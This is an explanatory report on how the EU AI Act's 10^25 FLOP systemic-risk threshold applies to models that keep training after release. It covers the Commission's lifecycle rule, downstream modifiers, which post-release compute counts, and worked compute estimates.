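# AI models that cross a regulatory training-compute threshold after release

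## The EU compute threshold and models that keep training after release

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk". This classification depends largely on training compute, and the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total.

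A company can estimate a model's total training compute at release, but some companies keep training a model while customers use it, and every update adds to the total. Suppose a company releases a model in January after 9.7 × 10^24 operations of training, just below the EU threshold of 10^25. It keeps training the model on fresh data and user feedback, and in May the total passes the threshold. The May model may be barely more capable than the April one, but its legal position may have changed a good deal. The company now has to work out whether this is still the model it released in January, which of the training counts, when it must notify the European Commission, and what obligations it has for the versions customers already have.

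### The threshold and the terms around it

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. For a typical language model, developers estimate the total with the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values, or weights, that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design and use only some of their weights for each token, so P counts only those active weights.

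The other, hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, the length of the run in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieves. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual learning, uses both methods and gives a small example in which 16 chips running for just under three hours at 30% of their peak use 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. It would take about 87,000 such runs to reach the EU threshold. The hardware method is sensitive to the share of peak speed. Replacing a flat 30% with values measured at each stage raised *Thomson*'s estimate for its large model by a factor of about 2.2. That model's total of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP is far enough below the threshold that the revision made no difference, but a revision of that size would put a model just under the threshold over it without any further training.

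Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the standard example. The model's provider is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time. Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces as amended, covers providers outside the EU on the same terms as those inside it.

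A model can enter the systemic-risk class in two ways. The first, under Article 51(1)(a), is by having high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because these are hard to measure, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The second, under Article 51(1)(b), is by a Commission decision based on criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

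The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model, although its training took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission has written on its help desk for the Act that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive for designation. Updates after release often aim to improve these capabilities, so a model could be designated well before its total training compute approaches 10^25 FLOP.

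### How a released model goes on training

Resuming pre-training takes more compute than any other way of updating a model. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens, and a provider can continue it later with newer data or with more material in some language or subject. In *Thomson*, continued pre-training and one stage of reinforcement learning together took 85% of the compute.

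More commonly, a provider repeats the post-training, the shorter stages that turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. These are fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training its earlier V3. These stages can still involve a lot of training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how, for its V4 series, the company trained a separate expert model for each field (mathematics, coding and so on) through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and then used those experts as teachers for one combined model.

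The newest method takes its training signal from live use. The clearest public accounts come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor updates Composer, its coding agent. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current version. The team turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions, and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so a user can use several versions in a day. In live comparisons on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Small gains like these are expected from this kind of training.

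Cursor had already done the same with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. They note that most other language model developers instead release a new named model every few months.

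Neither product fits the January-to-May case exactly. Cursor has not disclosed the total training compute for either, and Tab does one narrow job, so it may not count as general-purpose. Cursor has also acknowledged building a Composer model on top of Kimi, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, which would make Cursor a downstream modifier (a company that changes someone else's model) and bring in different rules. The two products do show that a company can retrain a model several times a day, at commercial scale, without its users noticing a release. A provider on that schedule would cross the threshold during a routine update, while one that works in named releases would cross it in a single visible step that it could plan for.

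### Which models the case concerns

The most powerful models pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP long before release, so they are in the stricter class from the day they come out, and further training does not change that. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the threshold.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows how close a real model can come to the threshold. It has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers gives an estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 97% of the threshold. Pre-training on about 3% more data, or slightly more than a trillion tokens, would put it over. It may already have crossed the threshold before release, because this estimate excludes post-training. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion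 tokens, comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

How far below the threshold a model can start and still cross it depends on the kind of update. Cursor's team does not say how many billion tokens it uses per cycle. If it uses two billion, and the model is the size of V4-Pro, each five-hour cycle adds roughly 6 × 10^20 FLOP, counting only the training step. At that rate, a model 3% below the threshold would cross it in about three and a half months, while one at half the threshold would need nearly five years. Light, constant updating therefore matters only for models already very close to 10^25 FLOP. A model at half the threshold would have to double its total training compute, which means a large new round of pre-training or very heavy reinforcement learning. Companies do run updates that large, but they do so knowingly.

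Nobody has a precise count of the models near the threshold. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it believes are below that level but cannot rule out. Several of the 33 are just over it, including Inflection-2 at 1.0 × 10^25 and Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, both at 1.1 × 10^25. The list ends around mid-2025, so both numbers are best read as minimums for December 2026. It also covers models worldwide, including any not offered in the EU.

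When a developer publishes too little about a model's training, Epoch AI estimates the compute from benchmark scores. In Epoch's own checks, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold of 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. Outsiders, including the regulator, would struggle to tell from a model's performance that it had crossed the threshold, so the provider's own records are the only good evidence.

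*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. Epoch's projection treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model and counts only models with a distinct training run above 10^26, so it excludes any model that reaches that total by adding up many smaller runs. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. As the leading developers move further above 10^25, the companies close to it are increasingly smaller ones, or large ones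 releasing their cheaper models, and they may have had less reason to prepare for the stricter class.

### The law in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties since 2 August 2025, including notifying the Commission of models with systemic risk. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. This later deadline does not apply to a model released in 2026 just below the threshold.

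Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It acts through its AI Office, which can demand information, ask for access to a model to test it, require a provider to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The office can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says these powers are for cases where talking is not enough. The office still prefers "technical compliance dialogue", the informal exchanges it has held with providers since 2025. A provider unsure whether its updates have taken a model over the threshold would most likely start with such a dialogue.

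Much of the detail that such a provider needs is in the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) rather than in the Act. The Commission published them on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began, and they include its view that a model and its later updates can form one continuous lifecycle. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a shorter web page about them, states that they are "not legally binding", but that they set out how the Commission reads the Act and will guide its enforcement. A company may read the Act differently, and the EU's courts could agree with it. But the Commission also imposes the fines, so in practice a company that departs from the guidelines needs a good argument and some willingness to go to court.

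*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union and also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. Its best-known change delays the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The law firm Steptoe points out that the regulation does not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose AI models.

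The regulation replaces only one paragraph of Chapter V, the part of the Act on those models. That paragraph, Article 56(6), covers codes of practice, which are voluntary documents that explain how a provider can meet its duties. The Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal implementing act. It now assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. Articles 51 to 55, which contain the threshold, the notification rule and the duties, are unchanged.

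Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, by delegated act. This is a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. The 2026 regulation restates that power in Article 97. According to Bertuzzi, experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but as of April it had not committed to doing so. With a higher threshold, a few months of updates would no longer change the legal status of models like V4-Pro.

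The regulation addresses high-risk systems that change after release. A high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and the recitals explain how this works. The regulation has no equivalent rule for general-purpose AI models.

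## When an updated model is still the same model

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the training of a model, so a company has to know what counts as one model before it can add up the compute. Suppose the model released in January after 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP has had another 4 × 10^23 by the end of May. If the May version is still the same model, the total is 1.01 × 10^25 and the model has crossed the threshold. If every update made a new model whose count began at zero, the May version would be at 4% of the threshold, and no series of small updates could reach it.

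The EU AI Act does not define when a modified model becomes a new one. Under its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, providers should manage systemic risks over a model's entire lifecycle, but the recitals do not specify when a lifecycle starts. *Recital 97* adds only that models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models", without specifying who must make the changes or how much change is enough.

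### The Commission's lifecycle rule

The European Commission applies the rule in paragraphs 22 to 24 of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds its general capabilities. Everything the provider does to the model from then on, or has someone else do on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle and makes no new model, however much work it involves and whether it happens before or after release. The paragraph numbers here are from the July 2025 text, whose own cross-references are sometimes three paragraphs off. The version that the Commission formally adopted in November 2025 appears to number its paragraphs differently.

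The Commission reads the word "model" broadly because common development practices make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Providers distil models (train one on the outputs of another), quantise them (store the weights at lower precision) and merge the weights of several into one.

Under this rule, the January and May versions are one model, and that model has crossed the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are also one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, even though the two have different names and behave quite differently. The provider draws up one set of technical documentation for each model and keeps it up to date throughout the model's lifecycle.

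A provider therefore cannot restart the compute count by calling an update a new model. It would have to pre-train from scratch, which for a model close to the threshold means using nearly 10^25 FLOP again.

The rule fits awkwardly with recital 97. The European Commission discusses the recital in its section on other companies that modify a model, but the recital itself is not limited to other companies. A provider could therefore argue in court that a heavy enough update by its own staff also makes a new model. Even if that argument succeeded, only the May version's release date and paperwork would change. Under the annex to the guidelines, a model built on existing weights inherits the compute that went into them, so the May version's total would still be 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP.

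### The draft that separated models from versions

Three months earlier, the Commission's AI Office had proposed a different approach. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which opened on 22 April 2025, distinguished "distinct models" from "model versions". Another large pre-training run by the same company would always produce a distinct model. A smaller modification could also produce one if it used more than a third of the compute threshold for the relevant duties.

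The draft therefore set two limits on extra training compute. For the duties of all providers, the limit was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft presumed a model was general-purpose (the final guidelines raised that threshold to 10^23). For the systemic-risk duties, the limit was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25, because the AI Office presumed that this much extra training would significantly change the risk. Extra training below the limit produced only a new version of the same model. The AI Office warned that this part of the draft was especially likely to change.

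At 4 × 10^23 FLOP, the May update would have been above the draft's limit for ordinary documentation, making it a distinct model for that purpose, but below the limit for systemic risk, where it would have counted only as a new version.

The lower limit would also have been nearly unworkable for a company that trains continually. By the earlier estimate, a model the size of V4-Pro takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP per five-hour training cycle. Six cycles would pass 3 × 10^21, so the provider would have had a distinct model to document roughly every 30 hours. This assumes that compute from successive cycles is counted together, which the draft did not settle. If it were not, a provider could easily have avoided the higher limit by splitting an update of 4 × 10^24 FLOP into ten parts, none of which would have made a distinct model for the purpose of systemic risk.

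The draft did have the clear advantage of taking the size of an update into account. A large update would have led to separate documentation and a separate risk assessment, from which a customer who had built a product on the January model would have learned that the May model was substantially different. Under the final rule, the customer has to work that out from revised documents.

Some companies wanted to keep the distinction and also use it to limit documentation duties. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry response from the lobby register of the German parliament, asked that providers have to update their documentation only for distinct models. It argued that requiring paperwork for every minor fine-tune could discourage safety improvements and expose sensitive data, and that outside companies making equally small changes had no such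 duty.

The Commission then removed the distinction but did not really answer this objection. Providers must still keep their documentation current throughout the model's lifecycle, and paragraph 24 does not specify how often a provider that releases several versions a day must update it.

The final rule seems clearly better for the threshold, because a provider keeps one running total and doesn't have to classify each update. The case for it is weaker for documentation, because "the same model" can now cover both a trivial adjustment and a doubling of the training. EU product law recognises that an overhaul can make a new product. The Commission quotes its own general guide to that law on this point, but applies that principle only to companies that modify someone else's model.

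### Identifying new models by their behaviour

Both approaches depend on how the provider trained the model. Another option is to test how much the model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, set out how a regulator might do this. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, which published it in October 2025. It does not represent the Commission's position. The study came out after the guidelines, but the pool of experts that produced it had already advised on them.

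The method that the study favours starts by testing the original model and the altered one in four broad cognitive domains. Each model gets a capability profile, which is a list of four levels. The distance between the two profiles is the sum of the absolute differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

Here C₁ to C₄ are the original model's levels, and C₁′ to C₄′ are the altered model's. If the distance exceeds some limit, the altered model counts as new.

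The authors chose this measure because it adds up over successive changes, as long as later updates do not reverse earlier ones. If six monthly updates each raise one of the four levels by 0.1, the distance from the original is 0.6. A measure based only on the largest change in any one level could be as low as 0.2 if the gains were spread across the domains.

This suits continual training, but only if the regulator always compares the current version with the first release. If it compared each version with the one before, it would find a distance of 0.1 every month, and the model might never count as new, no matter how far it had moved from the first release.

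The study also considers comparing the two models' answers question by question. It uses a statistic called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that both models pick the same option on a multiple-choice test. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. A value of 1 means the models always choose the same answer with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance.

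CAPA can detect changes that a capability profile misses, such as when an updated model gets the same share of questions right but different ones. But its results depend heavily on which tests the regulator picks. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by how broad their capabilities are.

They do not say how large a change makes a new model, which they regard as a policy choice. Without a threshold for this, nobody can apply the method to the May version. A model that improves as little as Cursor's Composer did would probably still count as the same model.

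Full testing is also too slow to repeat every five hours, so the study considers quicker proxies, such as the compute, data or money that went into a change. But the same amount of compute can have very different effects. Some fine-tuning methods train only a small set of added weights and use far less compute than adjusting all of them, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. The study therefore proposes experiments that apply each common technique at different strengths to several models, measure how far the models' profiles move, and test whether compute or data predicts the movement.

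The Act already has a test for changes to high-risk AI systems, the finished products built around models. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that operators have to anticipate which modifications will bring new duties, because a new use can move a system into a higher risk tier.

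General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so much of this test does not carry over to them. The part that looks more promising lets a high-risk system keep learning after release without counting as modified, if its provider described and assessed the changes in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered applying this to models that learn from their users. The provider would have to guarantee, before release, a limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour. They know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon.

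### Hard cases for the lifecycle rule

Cursor adjusts all of Composer's weights in every training cycle, so after a few months hardly any may still have the values they had at release. The JRC study mentions the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after every plank has been replaced. Composer is an easy case under paragraph 23 because the model's identity depends on its descent from one large pre-training run. It remains the same model even if every weight has changed.

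The rules are less clear when a provider replaces all the weights at once through distillation, training a new network on the old model's outputs and then serving it in the old model's place. Paragraph 23 mentions distillation as one way a provider may develop a "model", which suggests that the new network belongs to the old model's lifecycle. But the annex lets a provider leave the parent model's training out of the new network's total. Together, the two passages would allow a model's cumulative training compute to fall, which seems inconsistent with the idea of a cumulative total.

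Another difficult case is a second large pre-training run that starts from the old weights. A sentence in the AI Office's April text would have classed the result as a distinct model. The July text omits it and can be read either way. A lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run, but any later development "downstream" of the first such run continues the existing lifecycle.

Suppose the old model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the new run takes 9 × 10^24. The literal text favours treating them as a single model, because it covers any subsequent development and sets no upper limit, even though in ordinary language the new run is the foundational one. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 either way, since the compute used to train the old weights counts towards it. Whether the two are a single model does affect the release date, and so whether a model first released before August 2025 keeps its later deadline.

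Paragraph 23 does not address the problem of models that branch into several versions. A provider might pre-train a model with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, then make a coding version and a medical version from it, each with a further 8 × 10^23. Each version has had 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, but if both count as the same model, its total could be 1.06 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

It seems more sensible to count compute separately for each version, including only the training that led to it. The annex refers to the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the coding data contributed nothing to the medical version. This reading applies the threshold to versions, although the Commission's rule is about whole models. If the provider later merged the two versions, the merged version would include all the training and exceed the threshold on either reading.

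A product's name does not determine whether an updated model is still the same model. A model pre-trained from random weights is a new model with its own compute total and release date, even if the provider offers it under an existing name and web address. Outsiders cannot tell from the name whether the compute count has continued or restarted, so they depend on what the provider discloses.

### When another company does the training

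The lifecycle rule covers only the provider and anyone acting for it. Section 3.2 of the guidelines deals with downstream modifiers, such as a bank that fine-tunes a model on its own documents. Responding on behalf of the finance industry in *Consultation Commission guidelines to clarify the scope of the general-purpose AI rules*, AFME asked the Commission to treat such fine-tuning as business as usual for companies that deploy AI.

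The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Paragraph 63 of its guidelines gives an "indicative criterion" for this, which is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects few modifications to meet this criterion at present.

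The one-third threshold changed between the draft and final texts, although Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two, describes it as unchanged. In April it was a third of a fixed legal figure, and in July it became a third of the compute used to train the model being modified. The Commission explains that fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed figure would treat models of different sizes unequally.

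Suppose provider A trains a model with 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and releases it. Company B, which is independent of A, trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and sells the result in the EU under its own name. B used 31% as much compute as A, slightly less than a third (about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP). The modified model's total training compute is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

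A has no systemic-risk duties. Its model remains at 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, because B's work was not done for A and falls outside the lifecycle of A's model. The result could be different if B had fine-tuned the model through A's servers. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that whoever controls the weights may count as the modifier, and if that were A, its model would have crossed the threshold.

B is below the one-third criterion, so on the ordinary reading it is not a provider and has no systemic-risk duties either. The European Commission words the criterion more firmly in its published answers to common questions, where it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. So probably nobody owes systemic-risk duties for a model that is 5% over the threshold, although A would owe them if it had done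 the same training itself.

B should not rely on this too heavily. The criterion is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether B significantly changed the model. B is also so close to one third that a revised estimate of either figure could put it over. And a court would start from the Act, which has no one-third criterion. Under Article 3, a provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name, and B has arguably done both.

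If B did count as a provider, it would probably have the systemic-risk duties too, because the general presumption in Article 51(2) would apply to B's model and the compute used to train A's weights would count towards the model's total. The guidelines have an express rule only for modifiers of models that are already in the stricter class.

The outcome is different again if B does not know how much compute A used and cannot estimate it. Paragraph 64 then replaces the criterion with a fixed figure, which for a model outside the systemic-risk class is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. B's training used 75 times that, so B becomes a provider even though it cannot check whether it met the original criterion. B could easily lack this information, because the draft code of practice at the time had providers disclose their training compute to the authorities and not to the companies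 that build on their models.

The April draft expressly added the original model's training compute to the modifier's if the original was not in the systemic-risk class and the modifier knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original's compute. If the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the modifier was presumed to be the provider of a model with systemic risk and had to assess the whole modified model afresh. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed it, since A had no duty to assess the original. Under this rule, B would have owed the full set of duties.

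*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* asked for this rule to be removed. It argued that a small company could become responsible for a model with systemic risk by making a tiny change to a model just under the threshold, and might avoid even safety fixes as a result. It also objected that modifiers often do not know how much compute was used to train the original model, but this objection is weaker because the draft rule applied only to those who knew or should have known.

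The point about tiny changes is fair, but the Commission accepts that same result when the original provider makes the change. It dropped the sum rule from the July text without explaining why the two cases should differ.

A modifier can stay within the one-third criterion and still take the total past 10^25 FLOP only if the original model used more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If V4-Pro used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, as estimated, another company could do this by adding between 3 × 10^23 and 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. For any original model below 10^25 FLOP, one such modification can bring the total to at most about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP.

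Paragraph 63 refers to the compute used for "the modification" and has no rule for adding up repeated rounds by the same company. A company that retrains someone else's model every few hours, as Cursor has done with a model built on Kimi, would never use a third of the original compute in a single round. Adding the rounds together is the more sensible reading, because otherwise the one-third criterion would never apply to continual training by a downstream modifier.

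## Which training counts, and from what date

Article 51(2) of the AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the cumulative computation used to train a model. The article gives no start or end date for that training, so it does not settle whether training after release counts. Two official texts bear on the question and support different answers.

According to *Recital 111*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the training-compute total "includes" the computation used for activities meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model has produced). A provider could read "prior to deployment" as a cut-off and leave all later training out of the total.

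The other is paragraph 31 of the guidelines. If a provider's estimate is below the threshold, the European Commission expects the provider to keep monitoring its compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle" in case the total passes the threshold. The lifecycle, as the Commission uses the term, continues after release, and monitoring for that long would be pointless if no compute used after release could count. The wording looks deliberate, because three months earlier the AI Office had asked for monitoring only "over the course of training" in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025).

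Suppose a company releases a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 June 2026, after 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The model is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token. From that day, the company keeps training it on 500 Nvidia H100 chips and releases a new version every 30 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second, and the run achieves 40% of that, which adds about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP a day. The model was 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP below the 10^25 threshold at release, so the running total passes the threshold about 117 days later, on 26 September.

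### Three places to stop counting

On one reading, counting stops at the model's first release. This reading depends on three premises: Recital 111 explains what "cumulative" means in Article 51(2), "prior to deployment" limits that explanation to work done before deployment, and a model is deployed only once, on the day it first reaches the market. The Commission treats all later versions as the same model, which lends some support to the third premise. If all three premises hold, the example model stays at 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and never crosses the threshold.

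This result is hard to accept because a company could release an early version after 10^24 FLOP, train it with another 10^26 FLOP over the following year, and never trigger the presumption. A model with high-impact capabilities is still in the stricter class whatever its compute, and the Commission can also designate one. But both routes require evidence about the model's capabilities or impact, and a compute threshold is meant to avoid waiting for that evidence.

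Another option is to count training compute up to the release of each version. This keeps the first two premises but changes the third, so that the company deploys each version when it releases it. For the version of 29 September, "prior to deployment" then covers the whole summer's training. The version released on day 90 has used about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the one released on day 120 is the first to exceed the threshold, at just over 10^25. For the three days before that release, the training that crosses the threshold exists only on the company's servers and does not count yet.

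This reading depends on a distinction between models and versions that the Commission dropped from its final guidelines. However, it requires only that a model can be deployed more than once, not that versions are separate models, and the Act does not define "deployment".

On the broadest reading, training counts no matter how long after release it happens. Article 51(2) sets no time limit on the computation used for training, the recital only gives examples of what belongs in the total, and the model remains the same model throughout its lifecycle. The example model therefore crosses the threshold on 26 September, whether or not anyone outside the company has the new weights.

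The last two readings never differ by more than the time between releases. That interval is three days in the example and a few hours for a company that updates as often as Cursor. But with a release every 90 days, the first version above the threshold would be the one released on day 180, two months after the total passed it.

The wording of the recital favours counting later training, because "includes" normally introduces examples, and the same recital uses "means" when it defines high-impact capabilities. A provider could object that this reading makes "prior to deployment" redundant, which lawyers are rightly reluctant to accept, but the phrase can still separate training a model from running it. In its April draft, the AI Office used the recital to exclude techniques that improve a model's results during use, such as scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it plan or use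 tools.

Recitals also have limited legal force. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble of an EU act is not binding and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. Courts do use recitals to interpret unclear wording, so the provider's argument might succeed. The provider would have to persuade a court that "cumulative" is unclear, and then that the recital resolves the doubt by excluding training that the article appears to cover.

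The purpose of the threshold supports the same reading. Recital 111 uses training compute as an approximation of a model's capabilities. A day of training in August can add as much capability as a day in May. The legislators also acknowledged in the recital that a model's full range of capabilities may become clear only after release.

Compute used after release can be a poor guide to capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another study for the JRC, describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that took only about 2% of its original compute. Other updates use far more compute and achieve less. The same is true of fine-tuning before release, which the recital expressly counts, so a provider who raises this objection gives a reason to doubt compute thresholds in general, but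 not to stop counting at the release date.

A court would probably reject the cut-off at first release. The Commission's instruction to monitor the whole lifecycle fits best with a count that has no cut-off. A cautious provider would also use that count because it gives the earliest date for crossing the threshold.

### A twelve-month window

Legislators could also adopt a rolling window, in which training counts for a fixed period, say twelve months, and is then excluded. The present Act does not allow this, because it uses a cumulative total, which includes older training. The Commission's power under Article 51(3) is to change the threshold and add other indicators, so a window would probably require amending the Act.

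Counting only compute from a recent window has some advantages for models that keep training. Years of light, routine updates would not push a model over the threshold, and its provider would not have to keep compute records indefinitely. Old compute is also weaker evidence that a model is among the most advanced, since newer methods get more capability out of the same number of operations.

A rolling window can take a model back below the threshold even though the model keeps the capability it gained from older training. Suppose the company in the example did all its pre-training at an even rate between 1 March and 31 May 2026. With a twelve-month window, the total would still pass 10^25 FLOP on 26 September and would reach about 1.27 × 10^25 by 1 March 2027. The pre-training would then start to drop out of the window, about five times as fast as new training came in. The model would fall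 below the threshold around 8 April, and by June the window would contain only 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, all of it from updates. The model would leave the stricter class with several more months of training than it had when it entered. It would stay in that class only if the company trained on about 800 chips instead of 500.

A model can lose skills when a provider retrains it, but that depends on the training data rather than on how much time has passed. Raising the threshold more directly addresses the declining significance of old compute. Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the example model would take almost 15 years to reach at its present rate.

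### What goes into the total

In April 2025 the AI Office proposed starting the count at the large pre-training run and leaving out everything before it, including prototypes, small test runs and the tuning of training settings. The European Commission set a more general test in annex A.1 of the final guidelines. It wants providers to account for all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and always for compute that directly contributes to changing the weights.

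The count usually starts on the first day of the large pre-training run, but it can go back further. If a provider starts from an older model's weights, the compute used to train those weights counts. Compute used to generate private synthetic data before the run also counts. The test has no exception for training done before the duties began to apply in August 2025.

The annex contains two measures of training compute. For an ordinary general-purpose model, only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights counts. A wider, cumulative measure applies to models with systemic risk and to any assessment of whether a model has systemic risk. A provider approaching 10^25 FLOP therefore needs the cumulative count while its model is still classed as ordinary. A total it calculated earlier for its ordinary documentation may be too low, especially if it generated much of its own training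 data.

Erben and colleagues propose a different framework, which counts all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's weights. In doubtful cases, computation counts if it directly updates those weights or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. The results often match the Commission's, but not for synthetic data.

| Computing | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
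|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts only if the data depends on the model's current state |
| Generating public synthetic data | Need not count | Does not count if other models can reuse it |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Need not count | Does not count, but running the teacher does |
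| Training a reward model | Need not count | Does not count, unless the two models train each other |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Need not count | Does not count |
| Failed experiments | Need not count | Does not count |
| Merging in another model's weights | The other model's training counts | Counts, with any shared base model counted once |

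The case for leaving out reusable synthetic data is that it resembles any other dataset. A company can store it, sell it or train several models on it, and nobody counts the effort that went into human writing. Erben and colleagues also point out that a provider who buys such data may not know how much compute was used to generate it. They concede that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so the Commission's rule is closer to the legislators' text than an exclusion would be.

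The rule can add a lot to a model's compute total. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so the provider uses about 20 operations per parameter on generation for every token it keeps, more than three times what it uses to train on that token. The gap was far wider for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to train on it. Erben and colleagues would count the search, because the positions it produced were useful mainly for training that particular system at that stage.

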